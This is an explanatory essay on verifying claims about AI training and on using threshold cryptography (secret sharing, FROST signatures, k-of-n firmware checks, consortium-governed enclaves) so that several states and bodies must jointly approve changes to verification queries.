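# Threshold cryptography and multiparty consent for changing AI verification queries

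## What a verification query is, and why changing one is a form of power

AI verification means checking claims about how a developer trained, tested or used an AI system, preferably without giving the checker the system itself. A verification system answers particular queries about private models and data centres, and someone will have to change those queries as AI changes. Whoever can do so can also change how much the system reveals. Several proposals would therefore require a group to consent jointly to each change. The group usually consists of rival states, though some versions also include firms or civil-society bodies. Threshold cryptography, a family of methods that divide control of a cryptographic key among several parties, can enforce this requirement because a set number of the parties must cooperate before the key works.

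### Checking claims about AI

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification broadly as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Its examples of what might be checked include the number and location of AI chips, the data used in training, and whether a system serves a military purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prover, which may be a company or a government, that wants to show it complies with an agreed rule, and a Verifier that checks. The rule might require developers to test their largest models regularly for risks to international security, or to disclose how much computation they used to train them. Baker and colleagues consider only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code, and they admit that such a rule may still miss its policy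 aim.

Verification has recently become a more political subject. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries could turn shared goals into concrete, checkable claims. Opinions differ on how soon verification could work. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that checking AI work in data centres looks possible within a few years, given serious effort. The experts behind the UN brief disagreed more widely, with estimates for verification hardware that rival states could use ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Some builders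 have started pilots. Amodo is making a system that checks AI workloads by recomputing them on a rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

Secrecy makes the checking hard. Thieves and rival states want model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategic information. One solution is to do the checking inside a sealed system that releases only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which two sides agree on code that both can review, run it on inputs that each keeps private, and learn only the code's final results. The board adds that current chips probably could not guarantee this against every state.

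### Queries and disclosure rules

A verification query is a program that a verification system runs on private data or models to answer a question, and the answer leaves the system. Some queries are very narrow. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes an append-only record of a training run that can show whether the trainer used a given data sample or left it out. This would expose a developer who had trained on the questions used to test its model, or show whether one had kept a promise to exclude certain data. A broad query might return the detailed log of an entire training run, including snapshots of the weights taken during it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, count that as verification too, alongside far more private forms.

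A disclosure rule is a standing rule on which queries may run, how detailed the answers are and who receives them. The queries and disclosure rules in force at a given time make up the ruleset. Even a modest disclosure can draw on detailed records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggested that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among different uses, with outside auditors checking the reports. A week later, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) outlined how this could work. Each company would log its workloads in a database, and their sample entries list the user, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the model and the data. The public would see a few percentages. In one mock-up, capabilities research takes 20% of the compute and serving customers takes 51%. The same log could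 also show which employee launched which run on which dataset, and the disclosure rule keeps those details inside the company.

Even a yes-or-no query needs a disclosure rule, because repeated answers can effectively reveal the size of a training run. If the asker can choose any threshold and ask as often as they like whether any run exceeded it, each well-chosen question halves the range in which the largest run must lie. Ten answers narrow that range about a thousandfold.

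### Hashes, signatures, enclaves and attestation

People can meaningfully approve a query only if there is a way to identify exactly which program they are approving and to check that the machine runs only that program. Four mechanisms make this possible.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same hash, so a hash can identify a program, a dataset or a model. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key calculates from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype for documenting model training, records hashes and signatures during training so that an outsider can later check whether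 the files are still the originals.

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose enclaves that run only code both countries have approved, without revealing either country's sensitive data to the other. They doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

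An attestation is a statement, signed by a device's hardware, of which software the device is running. *RFC 9334*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. A protected part of the device measures the software, typically by hashing it, and signs the measurements. A checker elsewhere compares them with known-good values. The checker usually also has to trust the manufacturer, who vouches that the signing key belongs to sound hardware. Attestation can establish which program is running but not whether its query is too intrusive, so an enclave loaded with a very intrusive query yields an attestation just as valid as one loaded with a modest query.

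### From one bit to a full account

The design by Petrie and colleagues shows where extra information would come from. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second chip that can read everything going in and out. The guarantee processor writes receipts for the work done. Suppose three devices contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model. Software adds up the receipts to get X + Y + Z, then reduces the sum to a single claim, that the total is below some limit L. Only this claim leaves the system. An update that removed the final reduction would release the exact total, and one that also removed the addition would release each device's count. Neither update would need a new sensor or another inspection, because the receipts already exist.

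Some designs deliberately collect data before all the queries are settled. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps a cluster's network traffic and processes it for later verification, so evidence can be available before the parties have decided everything they want to check. If a system erased its records after each answer, a new query could cover only future runs, and nobody could recheck an old claim.

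Petrie and colleagues concluded that fixing the limits permanently is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions of the hardware. David Dalrymple, a co-author of their report, had included permanent limits in his original idea for the hardware. Each ruleset would restrict what later rulesets could contain, so that no update could, for example, oblige a chip to phone home. This would require a formal language precise enough to define "backdoor" or "phoning home". It would also require a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever update, which the makers would have to get right the first time. Even if both were achieved, the people with the power to set rules might decline to restrict themselves.

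A fixed ruleset would also become outdated. The size of a training run is only a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model, and Scher and Thiergart expect better algorithms and training spread over many sites to make limits on size harder to enforce. Someone therefore needs the power to change the ruleset, and Petrie and colleagues describe options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralize information and power. This risk is clearest when one party can rewrite the queries alone, because that party could turn a compliance check into a means of spying with just a software update.

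### Structured transparency

Researchers have already written about putting several parties in charge of a flow of information. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency" for the aim of allowing the wanted uses of information while preventing misuse. A system achieves this to the extent that it enforces predetermined standards about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

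Most arrangements reveal more than the checker needs to know. A doorman only needs to know a customer's age, but a driver's licence also shows him their name and address, and he wouldn't trust a date of birth cut out of the card. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. The traditional remedy is to have a trusted third party look at everything and pass on only the relevant fact. But the third party then knows more than anyone else and may misuse it, which they call the recursive oversight problem. Sealed computation eases both problems, because an auditor can learn the outcome of a test without seeing the material being tested.

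They break structured transparency into five parts and illustrate them with a letter. Input privacy is the envelope, which stops the postal service from reading the contents. Output privacy means leaving out anything that would let the recipient infer more than the sender intended. Input verification is the signature, which proves where the letter came from, and output verification is an unbroken wax seal, which proves that nobody tampered with it on the way. The last part, flow governance, guarantees to everyone with standing in the matter that the flow will keep to its intended use. Their example is a safe whose combination only the recipient has, which is a rather weak comparison because one person controls the safe. Their other example, a safe-deposit box that needs several keys, fits better because flow governance has to settle who has the authority to modify the flow.

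Their main technical candidate for flow governance is secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without seeing one another's inputs. It lets chosen parties jointly govern a piece of information, with cryptography rather than the threat of a lawsuit enforcing the terms. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, apply the idea to AI. They suggest that funders, collaborators and groups defending vulnerable people could share control over an especially sensitive model, and that researchers would get access only when several of them approved. For the related idea that all parties must sign before a large training run can start, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists. It lists as open questions how to manage the keys, what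 to do when a signatory does not respond, and how to choose the signatories.

Trask and colleagues point out that a well-enforced flow need not be a good one. Someone could train an algorithm on people's online activity with every privacy guarantee in place and still use the results to manipulate them. They ask of ideal information flows, "Ideal for whom?", and note that the designers' ideals may differ greatly from those of the average user. Requiring five parties to approve a query means that more people's ideals count, but only those of the five parties.

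### Five approvers and a proposed change

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, and a third bloc, C, install the same verification system in their large data centres. The system has five approvers, which are parties whose cryptographic keys count towards approving a change to the ruleset: A, B, C, a body representing AI firms (D) and a civil-society body (E). The current query for each data centre is "Did any training run here exceed 10^26 operations?", and the answer is yes or no. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Someone now proposes a query that would report the size and start date of every run.

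The present query releases at most one bit each time it runs, and the new one would release far more. It takes about 18 bits to give a run's size to two significant figures, within a range of six orders of magnitude, and the day of the year it began, so a report on forty runs would hold several hundred bits. How a rival could use this information matters more than the amount. From sizes and dates, A could estimate how fast B's developers are scaling up and perhaps when their next model is due. The firms behind D would worry about competitors drawing the same conclusions. There is still a real case for the change, because a developer could carry out a long series of runs at 9 × 10^25 operations each and the present query would return "no" every time. E might want the new query for that reason.

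People disputing a change like this tend to confuse four acts: approving a new query, running an approved one, receiving its answer, and changing who approves. Approving a query means consenting to the system running a particular program under a particular disclosure rule. How the system blocks a program that lacks this consent is a separate, technical matter. Running a query only starts the approved program, and a joint inspectorate could do so every month without being able to alter it. A party can also approve a query without receiving its answer. D might approve the new query and never see a report, while A and B receive the full list and E gets only a count.

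Computer security already assigns most of these acts to separate roles. Birkholz and colleagues describe one role that appraises the evidence from a device, another that relies on the result, and separate "owner" roles that set the policy each of them applies. One organization may hold several roles, which is how the acts become hard to distinguish in practice. Their list includes no role for appointing the owners.

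That job is the fourth act, changing who approves, and it directly affects who gains power from joint approval. It is also the easiest act to overlook, because it discloses nothing when it happens. If the approvers replaced D with an agency of state A, the query in force would stay the same and no new data would leave any data centre that day. But a proposal to list every run, which D had helped to block, could pass a week later.

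## Threshold: how cryptography makes several parties necessary

Suppose the agreement among the five approvers lets any three of them change the ruleset. This is a 3-of-5 rule. The general form is k-of-n, where n is the number of approvers and k, the threshold, is the number who must agree. In the simplest implementation, a secretariat would count the votes and sign each successful change with a single key, but every data centre would then obey whoever held that key, whether or not three approvers had agreed. Threshold cryptography removes the single key holder by splitting the key among the approvers.

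### A precedent in arms control

Engineers working on nuclear treaties faced a related problem decades ago. Monitoring equipment often sits in the state being monitored (the host) and sends its data to another state (the monitor). A host that holds the key for authenticating the data can fake a clean record. If only the monitor holds the key, the monitor can fake a violation, and the host can dismiss a real violation as fake.

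In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Gustavus Simmons (1988), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described a system that links private authentication channels, one contributed by each party. Each party need only trust the part it supplied, and no party has to keep any of the data secret from anyone else. Third parties can be confident that the data are genuine, because a forgery would escape detection only if all the parties had made it together (n of n).

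Simmons's method protected the data but did not control changes to the query. He assumed that a suitable data-acquisition system already existed and considered only the manipulation of its data, such as forging, modifying or resending a record. With his method, state A could be sure that a "no" came from the machine in B's data centre, but the method would not determine who may reprogram that machine to list every training run.

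Later work at Sandia moved towards ordinary digital signatures. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended them for treaties with many members, and *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* described a hardware module for a system that authenticated commands as well as compliance data. A signature on a command shows who sent it, but not that several states agreed to it. Simmons came closer to joint approval in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (1990), which discussed actions that two states want to be impossible unless both agree. Such an action might be the thing the treaty restricts or only a part of verifying compliance, such as changing a query. Secret sharing, the main ingredient of these schemes, was by then more than ten years old.

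### Splitting a secret

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about locks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five must therefore lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups of five cannot lack the key to the same lock, because together they have at least six members and should be able to open everything. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Our five approvers would need only ten locks and six keys each, but the numbers grow exponentially with the size of the group.

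Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. For a 3-of-5 rule, a dealer therefore hides the secret as the height of a parabola at x = 0 and gives each party a different point elsewhere on the curve.

Let the secret be 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping the remainder. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, to get

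f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

and gives each approver the value at its own position:

| Approver | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 + 3x + 2x² | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |
| Share (modulo 17) | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The positions are public and the shares are secret. C and D happen to hold the same number, but this doesn't matter because their positions differ.

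Any three approvers can now find the secret by interpolation, that is, by working out the only parabola through their three points. They don't need the whole curve, only its height at zero, which is a weighted sum of their shares. Each party's weight depends only on the positions. To get it, take each of the other two positions, divide it by the difference between that position and the party's own, and multiply the two results. For A, B and C this gives

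- A: 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3
- B: 1/(1 − 2) × 3/(3 − 2) = −3
- C: 1/(1 − 3) × 2/(2 − 3) = 1

The secret is then 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17.

If A and B try this without C, they can calculate only as far as 24 plus C's share. C's share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. If C held 10, for example, the secret would be 0, and the curve 5x + 7x² would pass through A's and B's points, as the real curve does. The dealer chose the other coefficients at random, so all 17 secrets are equally likely, and A and B know no more about the secret than an outsider. A faster computer would not help them. They could still guess the secret with a one in 17 chance of being right, so real systems use enormous primes, commonly one with 76 digits.

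Shamir's example was a company that wants three executives to sign every check. Each executive carries a share on a magnetic card, and a signing device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. That may be good enough for a company, but rival states would worry that the dealer knows the whole key at the start and that the device holds it during each use. Anyone who copied the key at either point could then sign without the other approvers.

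### Creating a key that nobody has seen

Few people could act as dealer for A, B and C. The parties would have to trust a dealer to generate good randomness, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them afterwards (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*). The alternative is distributed key generation, in which every approver acts as a dealer for a small secret of its own.

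Each approver picks a random parabola, keeps the value at its own position and sends each of the others the value at theirs. Each approver then adds up the five values it holds, one from each parabola, to get its share of the group's key. If the five secret contributions were 3, 9, 1, 15 and 13, the key would be 41, or 7 modulo 17. Nobody calculates that sum, and no two approvers could work it out by pooling everything they know.

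The group also needs a public key. Each of the five approvers multiplies a fixed public point G on an elliptic curve by its secret contribution and publishes the result. The sum of the five results is the group's public key. This multiplication is easy to do, but as far as anyone knows, it is infeasible for ordinary computers to work backward from a published result to the secret contribution.

An approver could sabotage this by sending the others values that don't lie on a single parabola, so that different trios would later get different keys. To prevent this, each approver also publishes the other coefficients of its parabola, each multiplied by G. The recipients can check their values against these products without learning the coefficients. An approver could also steer the final key by waiting to see the others' public contributions before choosing its own. Careful protocols therefore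 make everyone commit to a contribution before seeing the others, or prove that they know the secret number behind it.

### Signing together

FROST, the protocol that Connolly and colleagues specify, lets k approvers make a signature without ever rebuilding the key. It produces a Schnorr signature, which a single signer would make as follows. The signer has a secret key s and a public key sG. For each message, the signer picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and calculates R = rG. Hashing R, the public key and the message together gives a number c, the challenge. The signer then calculates

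z = r + c × s

and publishes R and z as the signature. Anyone can check it by confirming that zG equals R plus c times the public key.

The formula for z only involves adding secrets together and multiplying them by a number that everybody knows. The key s is itself a weighted sum of shares, so each approver can calculate its own part of z, and someone can add up the parts. FROST does this in two rounds:

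1. Each participating approver generates nonces and sends a public commitment to them (the nonces multiplied by G) to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Each approver returns its part of z, and the coordinator adds the parts together.

In the earlier example modulo 17, suppose A, B and C want to sign an approval, the challenge is 5, and their nonces are 2, 11 and 6. A calculates 2 + 5 × 3 × 12 = 182, which is 12 modulo 17. B calculates 11 − 5 × 3 × 4 = −49, which is 2 modulo 17. C, whose share is 0, returns 6. The parts add up to 20, which is 3 modulo 17. A single signer with the key 7 and the combined nonce 19 would have calculated 19 + 5 × 7 = 54, which is also 3 modulo 17. The three parties therefore produce the same signature without any of them handling the key 7. The overview of *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, a project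 at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the general principle that the key stays split even during the computation.

In the real protocol, each approver uses two nonces. In earlier schemes, an attacker who ran many signing sessions at once could combine the responses into a signature on a message that nobody had approved. FROST prevents this by having each approver multiply its second nonce by a number that depends on the message and on everyone's commitments, so a response that C gave for a yes-or-no query can't be used to approve a query for the list of every run. An approver must also never use a nonce twice, because anyone who saw the responses could work out its key share. A state would want to supply its own random-number generator to produce its nonces.

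A treaty secretariat could act as coordinator. It would choose who takes part in each attempt and could stall the process, but unlike the secretariat with a single key, it could not approve anything itself. The approvers could also work without a coordinator and send their messages directly to each other.

### Decrypting together

A shared key can also control who reads data. Suppose B's data centre encrypts its log of training runs with the approvers' public key. It picks a random number r, stores rG next to the log, and scrambles the log with a mask, which is the public key multiplied by r. Multiplying rG by the group's secret key gives the same mask. Nobody has that key, but three approvers can each multiply rG by their own share, and adding the results with the weights 3, −3 and 1 gives the mask. No approver reveals its share, and the mask doesn't open any other log.

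A signature gives the approvers control only if the machine is built to require it. Threshold decryption protects the log however the machine was built, so someone who steals the disks from B's data centre gets nothing readable. However, decryption reveals the whole log to whoever collects the results. To release only a yes or no, the parties would still need an enclave or a joint computation to process the log. They would also need some reason to believe that B encrypted the true log.

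### One signature or a list of three

A much simpler way to require three approvals is to have each approver sign the proposal with its own ordinary key. The machine in the data centre then checks that it has valid signatures from three of the five. This puts the 3-of-5 rule in the machine's software, whereas FROST makes it part of the key.

Cryptographers often prefer threshold signatures because they are compact. According to *Asynchronous BFT Asset Transfer* (2024), a list of signatures grows with the number of signers and can be checked only with all their public keys, while a threshold signature stays the same size and needs one public key. This matters in a network with thousands of participants, but with five approvers it saves only 128 bytes.

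The more important difference is who can see how the approvers voted. A list names A, B and E, whereas a FROST signature looks as if a single signer had made it. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes accountable threshold signatures, which reveal the signers, from private ones, which hide both the signers and the threshold. It also describes a compromise that Boneh and Komlo published in 2022, in which only the holder of a tracing key can identify the signers. Secrecy has some merit here, since a civil-society body like E might face retaliation for its vote. But if a new query turned out to be a way to spy on B's developers, people in B would surely want to know whether their own government had approved it.

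A threshold signature seems more convenient when the membership changes, because the approvers can pass their shares to a new group without changing the public key or updating the data centres. With a list, every machine needs the new member's public key. I think this inconvenience is an advantage, because it makes a change of approvers visible. Under FROST, an agency of state A could replace D as an approver and the machines could not detect it.

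Separate signatures are also easier than FROST to replace with post-quantum ones. A large enough quantum computer could work out a secret key from its public key, both for FROST and for the ordinary elliptic-curve signatures in use today. Approvers who sign separately can each switch to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standardized by NIST, and they don't all have to switch at the same time. Approvers who use FROST would need a threshold version of a post-quantum scheme, and no such replacement is ready. For a group of five, a plain list of signatures looks like the better default for approving queries. The case for threshold cryptography is stronger in decryption, where a list of signatures doesn't help.

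### NIST's work on threshold standards

No official standard for threshold signatures is close. Connolly and colleagues state that their FROST specification is not a standard, and NIST has left its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures in draft since August 2022. In January 2026, NIST opened a public call for proposals. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) sets out the call, which covers signing, decryption and key generation, among other things. For signature schemes that NIST has already standardized, a threshold version must produce signatures that pass the existing check, so that a device can verify them without special software.

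Brandão and Peralta planned for teams to submit complete packages, with code and performance tests, by 19 October 2026, and for a first report around 2027. That timetable has slipped. By November, NIST had collected 60 preview write-ups in three rounds but had not yet confirmed the deadlines for full packages. The previews include FROST, several methods for distributed key generation and threshold decryption, and at least three threshold versions of ML-DSA. The previews are short plans for later submissions, and the report that follows those submissions may only recommend further work.

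NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature schemes by 2035, except in hybrids that pair them with a post-quantum scheme. That date matters most for a treaty because verification hardware that states install in 2027 and expect to use for ten years would still be running then.

### Renewing shares and changing members

A patient attacker might steal one share after another over several years. Brandão and Peralta call such an attacker a mobile adversary and require every team to discuss how its scheme could recover, but not to build the recovery mechanism. Shamir had already suggested the basic remedy of switching to a new curve with the same secret.

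To do this, the approvers jointly create a random parabola whose height at zero is 0, and each adds the parabola's height at its position to its old share. If the new parabola is 5x + x², the shares change from 12, 4, 0, 0 and 4 to 1, 1, 7, 2 and 3. A, B and C still get 3 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 7 = 7. But a thief who stole the shares of A and B before the renewal and C's share after it would get 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 7 = 31, or 14, instead of 7.

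New members can join in much the same way. Three current approvers each split their own share among the new group, and each member of that group combines the pieces it receives using the usual weights. This produces new shares of the same key, and the new group can have a different size or threshold. Any three approvers could therefore add a sixth, or lower the threshold to two, without asking the others.

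Old shares remain dangerous because renewal doesn't change the key. Three shares from the original set still give 7, however many renewals have followed. If D leaves the group and keeps its old share, it needs only two more from the same set, perhaps from careless approvers who kept backups. Shamir noted that a departing member's share is gone only when it is inaccessible even to that member. If at least three of the remaining approvers destroy their old shares, at most two are left, which is too few to recover the key. But nobody can easily prove to a rival that they have kept no copy of a number.

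Simmons faced the same difficulty with missile crews. He wanted a commander to be able to hand out shares in advance, activate them during an alert so that any two of twelve officers could launch, and later withdraw that authority. Because the officers could not unlearn what they had received, both the activating information and the launch code had to change each time. The equivalent for the approvers is to generate a new key and have every data centre reject the old one. This is safer than renewing shares, but it gives up the convenience of a permanent public key.

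### What the proofs guarantee

Threshold schemes offer two guarantees. Fewer than k corrupted approvers cannot approve a change, and n − k absent approvers cannot prevent one. A blocking set, meaning a group whose refusal stops a change, therefore needs n − k + 1 members. For five approvers the numbers are:

| Rule | Corrupted approvers who still cannot approve | Absent approvers who still cannot prevent approval | Smallest blocking set |
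|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The first two numbers always add up to four, so increasing protection against corruption reduces protection against absence by the same amount. Shamir favoured n = 2k − 1, which gives 3 of 5 here and balances the two. He warned that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group. Under 5 of 5, the paralysis could be permanent, because no one could use the key again if a fire destroyed E's only copy of its share.

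For FROST, the first guarantee requires that the approvers generated their shares securely and that the attacker cannot reverse the multiplication by G. It then holds even if the coordinator is also corrupt. An attacker who has corrupted two approvers under a 3-of-5 rule needs to fool only one of the other three, so the guarantee does not mean that k honest approvers have to agree. The proofs are also about keys rather than the parties who control them, so a government that secretly controls three keys can approve whatever it likes.

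Standard proofs often assume that the attacker chooses which parties to compromise before the protocol starts, whereas an intelligence service would choose them as it went along. Brandão and Peralta would prefer proofs against this second kind of attacker, but because they found the problem hard, they ask only for a reasoned technical argument.

FROST alone does not provide the second guarantee. Once the coordinator has picked three approvers for an attempt, all three must finish, and a single bad response makes the signature invalid. The coordinator can test each response to find out who sent a bad one, then try again with someone else. FROST has no built-in way to identify an approver who doesn't respond, so the surrounding software must do that. Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, a protocol that wraps around FROST and keeps a few uncooperative signers from holding up the rest. Under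 a 5-of-5 rule, no protocol can help, because there is nobody to replace an uncooperative signer.

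## How a system refuses an unapproved query

Withholding signatures stops a query only if some mechanism prevents the query from running without them. One solution is a device that holds the data and rejects any query without enough signatures. Another is to split the data, or the key to it, among the approvers, so that a query can be answered only if they help compute the answer.

### A device that counts signatures

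Phones and laptops typically accept new firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, only if the manufacturer has signed it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, extend this check to k of n parties. It would run on the guarantee processor, the second chip sealed in with each AI chip, and they give the procedure as a short piece of code. The device starts with the new firmware, a pile of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a list of authorized signers with their public keys, and the number k. It then works as follows:

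1. It hashes the firmware.
2. It takes the next signature and skips it if the name is not on the list.
3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted a valid one under that name.
4. It checks the signature against the hash, using the public key on the list, and counts the name if the signature is valid.
5. It accepts the update as soon as it has counted k names. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

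Suppose the device requires signatures from three of five parties. Someone submits the query for listing every run, with two signatures from A, one from D, one from a state outside the agreement, and one that E made on an earlier draft. The device counts A's two signatures as one and accepts D's. It ignores the outside state's signature, and E's fails because the earlier draft has a different hash. Only two parties have validly signed, so the device rejects the update. If E then signs the final version, the next attempt succeeds.

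The procedure has no way to count votes against, so if B and C object, their objections never reach the device. Signatures also can't be withdrawn. If A signs in March and changes its mind in April, its signature still counts when D and E sign in June, unless the firmware contains a deadline. The code identifies signers by name, so a party whose public key is listed under two names could count twice. Whoever compiles the list has to check for duplicate keys.

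### Lighter rules for smaller changes

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some changes than for others. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a number in a parameter file, within a set range, might take a smaller majority. For example, a new query could require signatures from four of the five approvers, while moving the reporting limit anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations could require only three. This would make routine adjustments easier, and a device can readily check whether a number is within a range.

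However, changing a parameter can reveal as much as running a new program. Three approvers could narrow down the size of B's largest run by changing the limit repeatedly, and that size is much of what the four-signature rule was supposed to protect. A sensible rule would also cap how often the limit can change, perhaps at twice a year, and the device could enforce the cap with its own clock.

An update can also change the list of signers or k, the number of signatures required. Such an update must have at least as many signatures as the strictest threshold in the system. Otherwise, three approvers could get around a four-signature rule by rewriting the list.

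### Old versions and updates that nobody installs

Signatures on an old update remain valid after a newer one is approved. Suppose the approvers discover that the time the yes-or-no query takes to answer reveals the size of a run, and they approve a corrected version. Anyone who can load firmware could still reinstall the leaky version with its three signatures. Rollback protection prevents this by giving each version a number, and the device runs only versions whose number is above a value in its secure memory.

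Without rollback protection, B could also install a new ruleset, attest to it, and then quietly return to the old one. Even with rollback protection, a state could delay installing an update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a state that waits until the others have installed the update, so that only it can still break the new rules.

Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient if the device only attests to how its owner used the chips, because the attestation shows which set of guarantees it covers. A would see that B's machine was still answering the old query and could draw its own conclusions. Enforcement is harder, because a ban on training runs above a certain size has no effect on a chip whose owner never installs it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore make chips stop working unless they regularly receive a licence,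 which would specify the oldest version still allowed. The licence can arrive by any channel, so a data centre without internet access could still receive one.

In a system that only verifies, the user of the chips can always know what they are verifying and can always refuse, according to *International Security Applications*. As the host, B therefore has a veto over what leaves its own building as well as its one vote in five. The signatures show everyone whether B has refused an approved query, which will make the others suspect it of hiding something, or an unapproved one, which is only keeping to the agreement. This may be their most useful function when B controls the power supply anyway.

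The purpose of the device also affects how strong its enclosure must be. Petrie and Aarne think that verification needs only a tamper-evident enclosure, since nobody could open a large number of devices unnoticed. Enforcement needs an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in, for instance by discharging capacitors through it. Queries on secret data are a form of verification, but evidence of tampering comes too late for B if A already has B's list of runs. For these queries, the device should at least erase its data and keys at the first sign of a break-in, as Petrie and Aarne recommend for protecting confidential data.

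### Enclaves that a consortium governs

Companies can already use software that works this way in ordinary data centres. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source system from Microsoft in which operators, such as cloud companies, run the machines but cannot read the code and data, which sit in secure enclaves. The members of a consortium govern the system by voting on changes. In one example, which is very similar to a verification query, a group of banks runs a shared service in which only a financial regulator can ask for the names of account holders with more than a certain sum.

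The members vote under a program that the framework calls a constitution. According to Microsoft's documentation, it has three functions. The first checks that a proposal is well formed, the second determines from the votes whether it passes, and the third makes the change. A consortium can write almost any voting rule into the second function. By default, a proposal passes once a strict majority of the members has voted for it, which would mean three of the five approvers.

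Votes are programs too. An example ballot in Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* approves a new certificate validity period only if it is at most 365 days. E could similarly submit a ballot that approves a reporting limit only if it is at least 10^26 operations. The service reruns all the ballots whenever a new vote arrives, so a ballot that depends on the state of the system can change from no to yes.

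Microsoft also offers a sample constitution in which any member can veto a proposal, but only before a majority has approved it, because the proposal passes at that point. If A, C and D approve the list of runs within a minute, a "no" from B a minute later has no effect. A consortium that wants a dependable veto would have to wait for every vote, or for a fixed period, before deciding.

When members approve new compiled code, the service adds the code's identifier to a list. A machine can join the service and receive its keys only if its attestation matches an entry on the list, so a machine running an unapproved program gets no data. But the service keeps JavaScript queries in its database, where members can replace them without changing the identifier. An inspector who checked only the attestation would miss such a change, and would also have to read the service's ledger. The ledger is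 a permanent record that includes every proposal and vote in plain text, with the members' signatures, so anyone can see how A voted, which a FROST signature would not reveal.

In the system Howard and colleagues describe, members need not trust the operators or, under a suitable constitution, any single member, but they must trust the processor's manufacturer and assume that the code in the enclave has no mistakes. Recovery adds another risk. To survive a disaster, the service stores the key to its encrypted data in the ledger, encrypted with a second key that it splits into k-of-n shares for the members. Members are supposed to submit their shares to a new enclave, but any k of them with a copy of the ledger could combine their shares on an ordinary computer and read all the data without a vote. The members choose k, and they should not set it lower than the number of votes needed to change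 a query.

The framework is still in use, although Microsoft is withdrawing the managed version. Microsoft recommends that customers of that version move to Azure confidential ledger, which it also built on the framework.

dstack, a system for running programs in enclaves, withholds the keys instead. A list of approved programs sits on a public blockchain, and a separate key service gives a program its keys only if the program is on the list. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* explains that in the basic setup a single administrator can change the list with immediate effect. For serious use, Phala recommends adding two optional parts. One is a wallet that needs signatures from at least two thirds of its holders, with five to seven holders from at least two organizations. The other is a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution. With such a delay, B would see an approved list-of-runs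 query coming and could disconnect its data centre before it took effect.

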